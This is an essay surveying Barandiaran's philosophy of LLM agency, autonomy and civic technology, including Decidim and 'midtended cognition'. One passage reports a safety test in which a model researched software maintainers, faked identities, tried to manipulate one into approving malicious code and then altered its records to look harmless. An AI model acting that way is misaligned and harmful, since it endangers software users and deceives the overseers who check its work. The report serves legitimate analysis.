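They treat each operation as multiplying two five-digit numbers and allow an expert ten seconds for it, though one of them tried it and needed a few minutes. The total is 3.5 million billion seconds. Working 40 hours a week, or about 7.5 million seconds a year, Searle would need around 470 million years, which they round to 500 million. That is a few million lifetimes. Most of that time would pass before he produced the first word of the summary, because he would have to run the whole essay through the calculation first.

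The thought experiment relies on readers picturing a man with a rulebook and seeing that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Nobody can picture this procedure, so the intuition deserves less trust. That does not refute Searle, who could reply that shuffling symbols for 500 million years is no more like understanding than shuffling them for an afternoon. Barandiaran and Almendros claim only that intuitions formed at one scale may fail at another. They also cite an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of those 350 trillion operations in about a second, so the amount of computation does not set LLMs apart from people. Their own argument against LLM agency is about how a system is organised, and it would be the same for a much smaller model.

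### Parrots and Floridi

Emily Bender and colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that the name was useful against the early hype, but they now think it does harm because it suggests that a model merely replays the statistics of its training text. No collection of text could be large enough to record what follows every possible passage, so a model has to compress what it receives into something that can handle new passages. "Stochastic" describes the small-scale mechanism, and could describe neurons too. The name also underrates parrots, which are living agents with rich cognitive and emotional abilities.

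Barandiaran and Almendros worry that calling LLMs stupid machines implies that most of their dangers would go away if people stopped believing the marketing. They think LLMs have real powers, which bring risks whatever people believe about them. They do accept one part of the metaphor, that the machine doesn't mean anything by what it produces.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, describes LLMs differently. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he also finds the parrot comparison only partly apt, but he holds that LLMs act successfully without being intelligent at all. A sea wave affects the world but cannot learn to do so better. ChatGPT can improve its behaviour through training, which Floridi considers enough to make it a new form of agency.

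Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" and call LLMs collective intelligence without agency. They attribute the intelligence to the many people whose writing, code and corrections went into the model. They argue that Floridi's notion of agency is too broad to distinguish action from mere processing, that he cannot then justify denying the machines intelligence, and that calling them agents misplaces human responsibility.

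Much of this dispute is about the word "agent", because both sides deny that LLMs have intentions. Floridi's usage has an advantage for law and policy, which need a term for systems that act effectively and cause serious consequences, whether or not they are alive. He still defends it on those grounds in a lecture announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*.

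Barandiaran and Almendros have a stronger argument about intelligence than Floridi. His evidence in 2023 included ChatGPT's failure to name "Laura's mother's only daughter". By 2026, Cuffari and colleagues could list drug candidates confirmed in laboratory experiments and proofs of open mathematical problems. But these results are also hard to explain if a model is a talking library, because a library holds what people have already written, and nobody had written those proofs. "Collective intelligence" is a better explanation of where a model's abilities came from than of results that were new to everyone.

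### Which premises depend on performance?

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that LLMs easily count as agents under functionalism, which defines mental states by their role between inputs and outputs. For example, a person reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes an umbrella. If thinking consists of such inferences, an LLM can do it, even though its information about the rain comes only from text, as the person's does.

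They answer that this approach is too liberal about what counts as an action, and they contrast reaching for a bicycle with being blown towards it. A functionalist can explain the difference by saying that a desire to ride and a belief about where the bicycle was caused the first movement but not the second. The example therefore gives functionalists no reason to abandon their view, and the conclusion that language models are not agents holds only for readers who accept something like the 2009 definition. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, places accounts of this kind at the restrictive end of views on AI agency.

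The paper's remarks on performance are now outdated. Barandiaran and Almendros reported that LLM agents scored far behind humans, and warned that small errors accumulate when agents work unsupervised. In their example, a recipe that is 98% right still ends with eggshells in the mixture and the cake in the fridge. They cited ARC-AGI-3, which tests tasks that people can do without special expertise, as still hard for models. But they noted that rapid progress was making such tests obsolete, and that ARC-AGI had needed two harder versions in 2025 alone. Since then, models have produced the proofs and drug candidates that Cuffari and colleagues list. Models trained to reason at length also now reject a faulty step and try another unprompted.

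This removes one piece of evidence from the normativity argument but does not affect its main premise. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish between whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. They deny that LLMs can evaluate their own behaviour without outside signals, which is hard to reconcile with models that correct themselves halfway through an answer. But a model that catches its own mistake in a proof still does so by a standard that training gave it. Individuality and precariousness don't depend on test scores, so on Barandiaran's account a perfect score would not make a model an agent, and a very poor one would not disqualify a bacterium.

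### Would memory change the verdict?

On some theories, memory would matter a great deal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define agents as systems whose actions and goals always depend on their accessible history, their adaptive repertoire and their environment. They think an existing LLM-based architecture, combined with modules such as the chemistry system Coscientist, could qualify as an agent.

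On Barandiaran's theory, giving a language model memory answers the comparison with Leonard Shelby and strengthens the case for asymmetry, but does little for individuality. A surfer's skill fades without practice, so the habit has to sustain itself by being exercised. A model with fixed parameters writes sonnets just as well after a year without writing any, and its saved notes stay on the server whether the model performs well or badly. A system that kept learning in use and lost the abilities it didn't exercise would come closer to individuality.

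Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. Barandiaran's account of mental life points to competence. Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped to found, is closer to the enactive ideal than LLMs are, because the learner gathers its own experience and judges its actions by their later effects. Some versions also reward a learner for its own progress. But designers still choose the reward, and Rafiee and Sutton say that no machine yet has norms that arise from its own organisation.

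Others are trying to build the missing conditions. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) discusses a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), has a cryptographic key as its identity and must pay fees to persist. The paper treats asymmetry as fairly easy to achieve and leaves open whether paying the fees could become the program's own norm. The key seems to be the weaker part, because it identifies the program to others but needs no upkeep, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding its membrane. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes engineered versions of embodiment, participation in language and precariousness, and requires all three in one continuing "mortal" agent.

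Both projects face the question of whether an agent's norm is its own, which Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell helps to answer. The cell began to die at a point set by its own chemistry, not by a separate rule. If a programmer writes a rule that deletes an agent when its balance reaches zero, the agent is mortal only because of that rule. The norm would be the agent's own only if running out of funds stopped processes that the rest of the agent needed.

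Cuffari and colleagues discuss newer products that remember individual users and can manage a calendar or search for a computer monitor, and they keep the 2024 verdict that language models are not agents. They also remark that these interactions don't happen unless a human prompts them. This is their weakest reason, because a program can start an agent on a schedule, and one agent can start another.

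Another response is to assess the machine together with the people who use it. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, starts from the same family of theories, which treat cognition as embodied, embedded, enactive and extended. He calls LLMs "linguistic enactors" and integrated participants in human agency, because they respond in dialogue and change which goals and actions people consider. He doesn't attribute autonomy to them, and like Barandiaran he criticises Floridi's informational approach. He differs from Barandiaran in what he examines, and places responsibility in the patterns of interaction between people and machines. Barandiaran's conditions identify the one party in that interaction to whom the outcome matters, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold a pattern responsible without first identifying that party.

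### Revolt, obedience and harm

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of genuine agency may be a safety feature of the transformer, the architecture behind LLMs, and possibly an intended one. They reason that a system able to create its own norms could accept commands and adopt other people's aims, but could also revolt. They consider such systems both the most powerful assistants and the most dangerous. However, they give no evidence that anyone intended transformers to lack agency, and companies have worked hard to make models more like agents.

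Barandiaran and Almendros don't rule out artificial agents. Engineers have discovered the abilities of LLMs as much as designed them, and computation on this scale might also produce new forms of agency if its processes became organised in the right way. Transformers may never meet some of the requirements, such as having a living body. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right about revolt, researchers who try to give machines precariousness and norms of their own are working towards the more dangerous kind of machine.

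A system without norms of its own can still do serious harm. Fourie describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a cyber-security task. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code, which could do a lot of damage in widely used software. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. None of this behaviour requires a revolt in Barandiaran's sense. The model was pursuing a goal its testers had set, using methods they had not chosen, and a purpose-structured automaton trained on human writing has many examples of deception to draw on.

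Barandiaran and Almendros point out that people in power have always depended on other people, who can refuse, resist or rebel. An obedient automaton removes that check because it has no norms of its own to set against the commands it receives. Its obedience protects its owner from the machine, but it doesn't protect other people if the owner uses the machine against them.

Fourie argues that the law need not wait until the question of whether such systems are moral agents is settled. Corporations can own property and be sued, although philosophers still disagree about whether they are moral agents. He wants to allow the law to treat an AI system in a similar way when nobody can easily trace its actions to a particular person. Barandiaran and Almendros have a reason to resist this, since one of their objections to Floridi was that calling the machine an agent takes responsibility away from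 the people behind it.

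## Human autonomy and digital technology, from free software to generative AI

Long before ChatGPT, Barandiaran was asking how the design of technology gives some people control over others. He began as an activist.

### Hacklabs and open knowledge

In the early 2000s he was active in Metabolik, Bilbao's first "hacklab", or volunteer-run computer workshop. According to the *Metabolik* entry in Hackstory, a community wiki on Iberian hackers, about 15 people ran it from a squatted social centre. They held weekly meetings about Linux, taught programming and took direct action against copyright. Metabolik was also one of the bases of sindominio, Spain's first autonomous server collective, whose site hosts some of Barandiaran's early papers.

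In *Hacklabs*, an essay signed from Metabolik, Barandiaran (2003) passes on an observation from a mailing list that Madrid had installed public benches that nobody could lie down on. The design looked neutral, but it kept homeless people from sleeping there without a law or a police officer. The architecture of the internet regulates behaviour even more closely, and few people can see how. Barandiaran concludes that hackers who take systems apart and rebuild them are also changing relations of power.

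He published *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) on the same site a few months earlier, under a licence that let anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial use. It traces "autonomy" to the Greek for "self" and "law", and argues that a system must produce itself before it can produce its own laws. The bench, by contrast, imposes a rule that the person lying down had no part in making.

Ten years later he worked in Ecuador on FLOK (Free/Libre Open Knowledge) Society, a project to draft policies for an economy based on shared knowledge. *Buen Conocer / FLOK Society como proceso de investigación colaborativa y diseño participativo* (Barandiaran, Vila-Viñas and Vázquez, 2015) describes how the project worked. Barandiaran was a guest researcher at a state institute in August 2013 and January 2014, wrote the founding document with Daniel Vázquez, and coordinated the research team at first.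 He gave the opening lecture at the project's Quito summit in May 2014. About 500 people took an active part, including civil servants, hackers and members of indigenous communities. The organisers wanted the project to follow the practices it recommended for society, so they used free software and opened their drafts to public comment.

### Decidim, and how a proposal becomes policy

The 15M movement began in Spain on 15 May 2011, when people organising online and in city squares demanded a more direct democracy. Four years later, political platforms that grew out of it won elections in Barcelona and other cities. Barandiaran coordinated Barcelona City Council's directorate for democratic innovation from 2016 to 2018 and co-founded Decidim (Catalan for "we decide"), a free-software platform for participatory democracy. The city launched its site in February 2016 with software adapted from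 Madrid's, and the Decidim team released its own code a year later.

Barandiaran, Calleja-López and colleagues (2024), in *Decidim, a Technopolitical Network for Participatory Democracy*, use Barcelona's four-year strategic plan to show how a proposal moves through the platform:

1. The council published 1,300 proposals of its own.
2. For two months, residents could discuss and support these or add their own, online or at public meetings.
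3. The council studied the proposals, taking account of comments and levels of support, and grouped similar ones. It accepted or rejected each one and gave a reason.
4. It published a draft plan and took amendments for a month.
5. Over the next four years, anyone could check on the site how far the council had carried out the accepted proposals.

About 39,000 people took part, 15,000 of them in person, although some may appear in both the online and in-person counts. The council accepted 8,160 of nearly 11,000 proposals, and by May 2019 it had carried out 89% of the plan. These figures show that the council responded to people's proposals, but not how much the proposals changed what it did, since it may already have intended to do some of what it accepted.

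Barandiaran and his co-authors describe Decidim on three levels. At the political level, people use the platform to make decisions, as with Barcelona's plan. The technical level covers producing the software, including its code, licences and training. The technopolitical level, between the two, concerns how the platform works and who controls it. They use "technopolitics" to mean the way technology and politics shape each other. A community called Metadecidim debates the design on its own Decidim site, and since 2019 an independent association has controlled the code and the trademark. Every organisation that joins the project must accept a social contract, which requires it to keep the code free, protect personal data and let people trace what happened to each proposal.

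The book's abstract reports more than 500 institutions and three million users. The detailed count from July 2023 is 454 sites and 3.2 million registered participants in more than 30 countries. Those sites held about 158,000 proposals, roughly one for every 20 participants, so most participants had never made a proposal. The figures for Brazil also differ, from 375,000 participants in one chapter to 3.5 million in the acknowledgements.

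In 2022 the international organisation People Powered evaluated 30 participation platforms and gave Decidim the highest score among the complex ones. Barandiaran and colleagues are much more critical of how institutions use the software. They report that most institutions use only a few of its functions, often with no voting and little or no open debate, and rarely hand over real decisions. When Barcelona tried to hold a referendum on public control of its water, the water company Agbar fought it through the courts and the media. Few social movements have adopted the platform. Most of the programmers are young Western men, despite efforts to change this, and the project still depends heavily on money from Catalan institutions. In the book, Barandiaran and colleagues also warn of "participatory washing", in which a government uses the platform to hide a lack of democracy.

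### Can a group be autonomous?

Barandiaran also had a theoretical interest in 15M, which was spread across squares and social networks and had no membership list showing who belonged to it. In *Defining Collective Identities in Technopolitical Interaction Networks* (2020), he, Antonio Calleja-López and Emanuele Cozzo approached group identity through interaction. This approach resembles the individuality condition, by which an agent draws its own boundary.

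Metadecidim is a clearer example of how the idea might apply to a group. The community produces the software and uses it to meet, argue and decide what to build next. Barandiaran and colleagues note that the product helps to sustain the network that produces it, much as a cell's membrane contains the reactions that produce it. They call the project precarious but autonomous, and insist that autonomy never means self-sufficiency. For them, autonomy includes freedom from the logic of commercial platforms, the power to decide the project's own conditions, and the capacity to question them and create new ones.

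The comparison with a cell is weaker for norms. A cell that stops maintaining itself has failed by its own standard, but a community might vote to close because it has done its job or found better software, and its members could rightly count that as a success. Closing a group can therefore serve its members' purposes, and democracy is about those purposes rather than the group's survival.

### Interfaces that form habits

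Marta Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran applied the theory to individuals in *Personal Autonomy and (Digital) Technology* (2023). They define technical behaviour as changing parts of the body or the environment to constrain or regulate other interactions, and technology as what this behaviour leaves behind. The Madrid bench fits the definition well because the designer's decision still regulates how people use the street long after the designer has left.

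An app can regulate behaviour more closely because people use it many times a day, and repetition sustains habits. If a phone makes it easy to check a feed and awkward to stop, the habit can soon sustain itself without further persuasion. Users still perform every movement themselves, but someone else has arranged the conditions in which they act.

Barandiaran's theory treats a person's habits as a web in which they compete with and support one another. This suggests that an interface weakens autonomy when the habit it encourages crowds out the others and the person can't adjust the conditions that keep it going. Outside influence alone doesn't weaken autonomy, since schools, parents and, for a surfer, the waves also shape the conditions in which habits form.

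In a 2024 paper with P. González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran also wrote about the attention economy, the business of capturing and selling people's attention. Television advertising mostly works by creating desires. Online services can also arrange what people notice and what they can do next, for example by putting a "buy" button beside a product. Generative AI goes further, because it can take part in forming what a person wants to say or do.

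### Midtended cognition

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025), accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese*, opens with a conversation at a conference. Someone says that Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse," and the speaker thanks the colleague and finishes the sentence with it, using someone else's word to express an opinion the speaker already held.

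They call this midtention. They define it as taking place when what a generative system produces becomes a constitutive part of a person's intentional creation of something, such as a text, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. The person has to adopt the machine's contributions as part of what they are making, not just work alongside the machine.

This differs from intended action as described by philosophers such as Donald Davidson, in which a person's desire and their belief about how to satisfy it cause the action. Writers often find out what they think by writing, so their intention takes shape as they write. Enactivists already accept this, but they assume that only the person generates anything and that the pen and paper merely respond.

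Midtention also differs from extended cognition. In the standard example, by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's, keeps a museum's address in a notebook, which serves as his memory. The notebook is useful because it stays the same, whereas a generative system produces new material and anticipates its user. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare such a system to clay that starts to shape itself in the potter's hands, guided by the history of pottery and the potter's earlier work. They also describe a smart racket that corrects a player's strokes at a scale the player doesn't notice, so the player may still feel completely in control. A tool that feels like part of the body may therefore not be fully under its user's control.

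They grade these cases along two dimensions. Width is how much of the person's work and context the system draws on, and depth is how fine-grained the exchange is. In academic writing, the levels look like this:

| Level | Width: what the system draws on | Depth: the scale of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The last word typed | A finished work |
| 1 | The previous sentence | A sentence or paragraph |
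| 2 | The whole text and the notes for it | A word |
| 3 | Related material, such as papers to cite and the journal's guidelines | A letter, usually below awareness |
| 4 | Everything the writer has written and read | The body's sense of itself, as with a prosthesis |
| 5 | (none) | Brain activity |

Exchanges of finished works or whole paragraphs, including most chatbot use, count as conversation. Midtention begins at a smaller scale, with words and movements. The deepest level is "introtension", in which a device would intervene directly in brain activity.

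Suppose a writer working on an article stops after "his writing is too". Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave ChatGPT nearly the same opening, and it continued with "dense and abstract for some readers." A model tuned to the writer's emails and papers might suggest "abstruse". That would be an exchange at depth 2 with a width close to 4. If the writer accepts the word, it becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. The model's loop of predicting and adding words then runs inside the writer's loop of composing and revising.

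The writer's reason for accepting the suggested word matters. The word may be what they were about to type, or what they would have found after an hour's reading. They may also accept it because it sounds familiar, they are tired, or they suspect the machine writes better than they do. All of these cases count as midtention, since the definition requires only *some sense* of authorship. That sense can be mistaken, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that it does not guarantee authentic work. A better measure of autonomy is whether the writer would have noticed and rejected a wrong word.

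### Is it different from a human co-author?

By the paper's own definition, working with generative AI isn't different in kind from working with another person. The definition allows the generative system to be "artificial or otherwise", and the opening example puts a human colleague in that role. Jazz musicians who improvise together also form one another's intentions note by note, and an editor who changes single words as the writer works would qualify too.

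Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that writing with a machine differs from writing with a person because the machine is not an autonomous agent, so the user can't negotiate with it as they would with another person. A human co-author can take offence or refuse to put their name to a claim, and has to live with the published result. A model will often change its answer when a user objects, but it has nothing to lose whether the user is right or wrong.

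A more practical difference is who controls the suggestions. Human editors can also have hidden loyalties, for example to an advertiser, but each works with a limited number of writers, while one company can tune a model that completes sentences for millions of people. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner hesitating over the wine list when a voice from the diner's smart glasses suggests a particular txakoli, a Basque white wine, that suits both the meal and the diner's taste. Two other wines would have been equally suitable, but the txakoli's producer paid for the suggestion. They call this an "intention economy". An academic version would be a writing assistant that recommends papers from universities that had bought a marketing package.

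A language model can't be judged by how closely it fits its user, which is the usual test of a good personal tool. The more closely a notebook fits its owner, the more it seems to be part of their thinking. A model can fit its user just as closely while also serving its maker, and the user can't tell this from the fit.

They also warn that people may lose creative abilities they stop exercising, as drivers lose fitness. But they see benefits too. For example, a writer could treat a model's suggestion as the obvious answer and deliberately avoid it. Their forecast that generative AI might be reaching a plateau was wrong, but progress doesn't necessarily lead to more midtention. A model that can write a whole report makes it easier to hand the task over, and they would class that exchange as conversation.

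### Who controls the machines?

LLMs are built from the writing of a vast number of people, and running them takes computation that Barandiaran and Almendros call "resource-hungry". Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that societies made schools and libraries public, but generative AI comes mostly from private companies, and only a few can afford to develop it. They expect these companies to act as social media firms did, first winning users' trust and then looking for ways to make money from users' behaviour.

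They also foresee a "generative class" of workers whose main job is to steer machines within a larger digital production line. In their view, this could alienate people more deeply than factory work did, because it involves their intentions as well as their physical labor. Other workers may be replaced altogether. The paper describes AI taking over the work of intermediaries such as secretaries, lawyers and family therapists. This makes Barandiaran and Almendros's worry about obedience more concrete, because a secretary can refuse to send a letter and a lawyer can refuse to file a dishonest claim. AI models can be trained to refuse some requests too, but the companies that train them decide which ones.

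Barandiaran's answer is to make models open. He and Pérez-Verdugo argue that a user can't know whose interests a model serves unless it is fully open-source, explainable and audited by people the user can trust. By 2025 Barandiaran and Almendros could list several openly available models whose benchmark scores were within a few percentage points of the best commercial ones. Such models weaken a few companies' control over access to the technology. But they don't meet all of Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's conditions, because someone can download and run a model without learning what its developer trained it on.

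He also wants people to govern AI together. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should learn what people want from human feedback instead of pursuing a fixed goal. They argue that people can properly judge such approaches and put them into practice only by democratic means, and they suggest using the platform Decidim to do so. They admit that AI-driven bots could overwhelm the process unless the platform verified its participants. The harder obstacle is getting institutions to give up control. Barandiaran and colleagues found that city halls adopted the platform but kept the decisions for themselves, and AI companies have even less reason to give up theirs.

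Barandiaran's recent work extends the concept of autonomy further. *Outonomy* (2025), an open-access book that grew out of a research project of the same name, treats autonomy as reaching beyond the individual and depending on others. One chapter, *Autonomy and Its Limits in Social-Ecological Systems* (Cabello, Merlo and colleagues, including Barandiaran, 2025), applies this idea to the relations between societies and their environments. It also revises the idea in light of those relations, so that an account of autonomy has to include its dependence on the planet.

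If everyone depends on other people, tools and ecosystems, the objection to depending on a company's language model has to be that the dependence is one-sided, rather than to dependence itself. Jazz musicians influence one another, and Decidim's users can help redesign the platform they use. Someone who uses a commercial model to complete their sentences can accept or reject each word it suggests, but has almost no say in how the company tunes the model.
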